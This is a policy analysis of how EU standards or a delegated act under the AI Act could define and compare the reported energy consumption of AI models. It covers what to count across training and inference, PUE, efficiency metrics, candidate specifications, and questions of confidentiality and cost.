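Annex XI requires documentation of the energy consumption "of the model" but does not specify which stages of development count. Developers usually test ideas in smaller experiments before the main training run, and some of their large runs fail. After the main run, they usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further to follow instructions or do particular tasks.

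If a standard counted only the final training run, which would be simplest, a developer that wasted half its computing on failed runs would look as efficient as one that wasted none. The wording of Article 40(2) also favours a wider count, because it concerns energy-efficient "development", which includes experiments.

A wider count makes it harder to decide which model the energy belongs to. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that Google makes some of its smaller Gemini models by distillation, using a larger model as the teacher. Leaving the teacher out of a smaller model's figure understates the energy used to make it, but including the whole teacher in every small model's figure counts the same electricity several times. *AI’s environmental footprint*, from the telecoms company Orange, gives this kind of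 sharing as a reason why the impact of any single AI system is hard to measure. A standard could avoid most of the problem by requiring providers to report separate figures for the final run, for fine-tuning, and for experiments and failed runs, and to name any teacher model without adding its energy to the total.

### Which equipment counts?

The AI chips use only part of the electricity. Their servers also contain ordinary processors and memory, and the data centre uses electricity for cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, overhead such as cooling and power conversion adds 20% to the computing equipment's energy use.

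In a hypothetical example, a provider trains a model on 10,000 chips for 60 days (1,440 hours), and each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts throughout.

| What the provider counts | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 10,000 × 0.7 kW × 1,440 hours | 10,080 MWh |
| Chips and other server parts | 10,080 × 1.3 | 13,104 MWh |
| All of this plus data-centre overhead | 13,104 × 1.2 | about 15,700 MWh |

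A provider could report the same run as 1.0 × 10⁴ or 1.6 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours, rounded to two significant figures as the Model Documentation Form allows. If experiments and failed runs used as much electricity as the run itself, a provider that included them would report 3.1 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours.

The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, suggests the 30% allowance and the PUE of 1.2 for converting chip energy into a fuller estimate of energy use. Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, which would lower the last figure in the table to about 14,300 megawatt-hours. A standard would therefore have to specify when a provider may use a default value and when it must use the actual one.

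Elsworth and colleagues at Google found a larger gap when they measured inference. In May 2025 the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours with all the equipment included, but 0.10 watt-hours by a narrower method modelled on earlier benchmarks. Of the 0.24 watt-hours, AI chips accounted for 0.14, processors and memory for 0.06, data-centre overhead for 0.02, and idle machines kept ready for surges in demand for 0.02.

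The difference comes partly from the choice of data centres. The narrower figure counts only the chips, and only in the 10% of data centres that needed the least energy per prompt. Across all the data centres, the chips alone used 0.14 watt-hours. The choice of sites explains 0.04 watt-hours of the gap, and the missing equipment explains 0.10. A standard that listed the equipment but let providers pick their best sites would still produce figures below the average for all their sites.

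Even the full figure leaves out training, external networks and users' own devices. To get its "median", Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that handles the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. The few prompts that use far more energy than the rest barely affect the result. This method makes sense for describing a typical prompt, but an authority interested in total consumption would need the total or the mean, and the paper gives neither.

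### Measured and estimated power

Annex XI accepts estimates, so a standard would need rules for both estimates and measurements. The crudest method multiplies a chip's maximum rated power by the hours of use. If the chips in the example had drawn 80% of their maximum on average, they would have consumed 8,064 megawatt-hours, not the 10,080 this method gives. A provider that assumes full power but ignores servers and cooling makes two opposite errors, so the total may look reasonable by accident.

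Software can read how much power the chips draw while they run. Google goes further and measures at its servers' power supplies, then matches the readings to the jobs each machine was running. This is the best of the three methods, but it requires control of the data centre.

Energy measurements are comparable only if the test conditions match. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurement methods whose results differed sixfold for the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One implied about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and the other about 3,600. Batch size, the number of requests a chip handles at once, probably explains some of the difference. The AI Energy Score tests one request at a time, whereas commercial services process many together and so use less energy for each.

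### Energy use and energy efficiency

Energy use is a total, while efficiency is the useful output per unit of energy. Annex XI requires information on energy use, while Article 40(2) is mainly about efficiency. Total use can rise even as efficiency improves. The energy for a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, according to Elsworth and colleagues, but Google's total electricity consumption grew from 2023 to 2024.

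A standard for inference efficiency would have to define the unit of output against which energy use is measured. Suppose one model uses 1 watt-hour per 1,000 tokens and answers a question in 200 tokens, while another uses 0.5 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens but needs 1,000 tokens for the same answer. The second model is twice as efficient per token, but it uses 0.5 watt-hours per answer, compared with 0.2 for the first. Energy per completed task would be a fairer measure, provided the standard specified the tasks and how good an answer must be to count as success.

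Training efficiency is harder to define because the output is a model, and a more capable model may justify a larger run. Calculations per kilowatt-hour are easy to count but measure only the hardware's efficiency, so a developer that performed twice as many calculations as necessary on efficient chips would still score well. Measuring training efficiency therefore requires some measure of capability, and any benchmark used will become outdated as models improve.

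### How little developers disclose

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) argues that developers have become less open about environmental costs as their models have grown, and that inaccurate estimates have spread in the absence of data. Arcep (2025), France's regulator for telecoms, post and press distribution, cites the paper's figures for 754 models released between 2010 and early 2025. Developers published no environmental information for 84% of the models. For 14% they gave only indirect information, such as the model's size, and for 2% they gave direct measurements, such as energy consumption. The sample covers 15 years, so it does not show how the largest providers behave today.

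The figures that companies publish are difficult to compare. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours but did not explain what the number included, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT used more or less energy per prompt than Gemini. The French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model, but its headline figures are for greenhouse gases, water and materials, not electricity.

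### The Commission's study and a possible label

Kroet (2024) reported in *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act* that Commission officials described a two-step plan in November 2024. Laura Jugel of the AI Office said that the Commission was asking "the standard groups" for a method of comparable documentation. Her colleague Kilian Gross added that the Commission could put a methodology in a delegated act once it had one. The Commission has since made more visible progress with its own study.

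The Commission invited bids for that study in 2024, according to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*. The contractor is to estimate the current and future carbon footprint of AI, develop a way to measure compliance with the Act's energy objectives, and explore an energy and emissions label.

A consultation for the study opened in April 2026. It ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commission sought data on computing, electricity and hardware, including data-centre overheads, and on measurement methods and assumptions. The Commission also asked which indicators of AI performance would be suitable, and any measure of efficiency depends on that choice. Jones does not mention failed runs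 or experiments, though in the example above they make more difference than the choice of equipment.

The Commission addressed the consultation to organisations that develop or deploy AI, and to their suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*. These respondents know what data exists, but many would also benefit from a narrow definition. They answered an anonymous questionnaire, and the AI Office promised a summary of the combined results but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

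The EU's new label for data centres suggests what an AI label might look like. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reported that the Commission approved the scheme in September 2026, subject to two months of scrutiny by Parliament and the Council. The Commission planned colour-coded classes for energy and water efficiency, with the energy class based on power usage effectiveness (PUE). It is also consulting on minimum performance standards for data centres until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

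A data-centre label cannot replace a label for AI models. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) compares a building's total energy use with that of its computers, so a wasteful model does not worsen the rating of a well-cooled building. An AI label would need a measure of useful output, which the data-centre scheme does not include.

### Specifications the EU could adopt

The EU would not have to start from nothing. G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists more than a dozen methods, tools and company studies. These are the main candidates:

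| Specification | Lead organisation | Stages covered | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T L.1801 / ETSI ES 204 135 | The UN's telecoms agency and ETSI | Training and inference | Life-cycle environmental impacts |
| IEEE P7100 | IEEE, an engineers' association | Training and inference | Energy, water, emissions, materials, calculations per kWh |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 | France's standards body | Training and inference | Life-cycle environmental impacts |
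| Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI | Green Software Foundation | Training and inference | Carbon emissions per unit of output |
| AI Energy Score | Salesforce, Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University | Inference | Electricity |
| ML.ENERGY | University of Michigan | Training and inference | Electricity |

The list also includes two technical reports, ISO/IEC TR 20226 and JTC 21's TR 18145, but these only provide background for future standards.

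IEEE P7100 looks closest to what Annex XI requires. It measures energy in kilowatt-hours and includes a method for separating AI work from other computing on shared machines. The ITU and ETSI specification has an institutional advantage because ETSI is one of the three bodies from which the Commission can request a European standard. But the specification's life-cycle approach covers raw materials as well as electricity, which is far more than a provider has to document under the Act.

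The Green Software Foundation promotes its own specification as a foundation for harmonised standards and points out that it builds on an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024. Its weakness as a basis for an energy standard is that it measures carbon emissions, which depend on the source of the electricity as well as the amount. At Google's emission factors for 2024, the same 0.24 watt-hours for a Gemini prompt come to about 0.02 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent if Google gets credit for the clean energy it buys, and about 0.08 grams if it does not.

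The AI Energy Score is better suited to a label than to Annex XI. Hugging Face, the company that hosts it, runs all the official tests on Nvidia H100 chips and counts only the energy those chips use. This makes the models' scores comparable but does not show how much energy a provider uses on its own equipment, which in Google's case includes chips it designed.

### A standard, a delegated act or a revised Code

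Arcep argued in November 2025 that the EU could use Article 40 to develop a common method, drawing on AFNOR's specification. It wanted the largest providers to disclose information using that method so the public could compare models. It also suggested giving national regulators a legal mandate to collect environmental data, as Arcep already does in France.

The Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025 announced a forthcoming standardisation request on documenting the energy use of AI systems and general-purpose models. Arcep welcomed the announcement. That announcement may be why the Bundesnetzagentur describes such a request as already issued.

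A standard would draw on engineers' expertise and could bring a presumption of conformity. But it is the slowest route, and because it would be voluntary, it would not guarantee comparable figures.

A delegated act under Article 53(5) would bind every provider that has to document its energy use. This power exists to make the documentation comparable and verifiable, which the Code's form fails to do. The Commission could take the technical content from an existing specification. But a method fixed in law could become outdated, since changing it would require another delegated act.

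Revising the Code would probably be quickest. The form could require separate figures for chips, servers and overhead without changing the Act. But only signatories would have to follow it, and the Commission says it cannot amend the Code itself. A revised form would be a useful stopgap while the Commission prepares a delegated act, which would do more to make the figures comparable.

### Confidentiality and cost

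Developers have a legitimate reason to keep secret how much energy training used. Chips' power ratings are public, so a competitor could use the energy figure to estimate how much computing went into a model. But developers could keep the figure from the public and still measure it by a common method, since authorities must already keep the documentation confidential.

The data-centre rules show that comparable reporting can leave the public with very little information. Operators of larger data centres have to report to an EU database, but Lenoir, Valdivia and colleagues know of no civil society group that has successfully requested the data (*Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive*). Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has filed a complaint that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual sites secret (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy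 and water use*). The complaint relies on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. For AI models, one compromise could be a label that shows an efficiency class without revealing the total energy used in training, though outsiders would have to trust the authority that checked it.

Cost is a stronger objection for small providers. Jugel cited the burden on companies as a reason to look for a common method. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a campaign group, replied to critics of mandatory measurement that easy-to-use tools already existed. Such tools can measure the power that chips use, but a company renting a few servers cannot measure whole data centres as Google did. For everything beyond the chips, it would need figures from its cloud supplier or default allowances.

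Large developers have less reason to object to measuring their energy use. At an assumed price of €100 per megawatt-hour, the electricity in the hypothetical example would cost about €1.6 million, so somebody is already metering it. If a standard set its default allowances slightly above typical values, small providers could use them with little disadvantage, and large ones would have an incentive to report real measurements.
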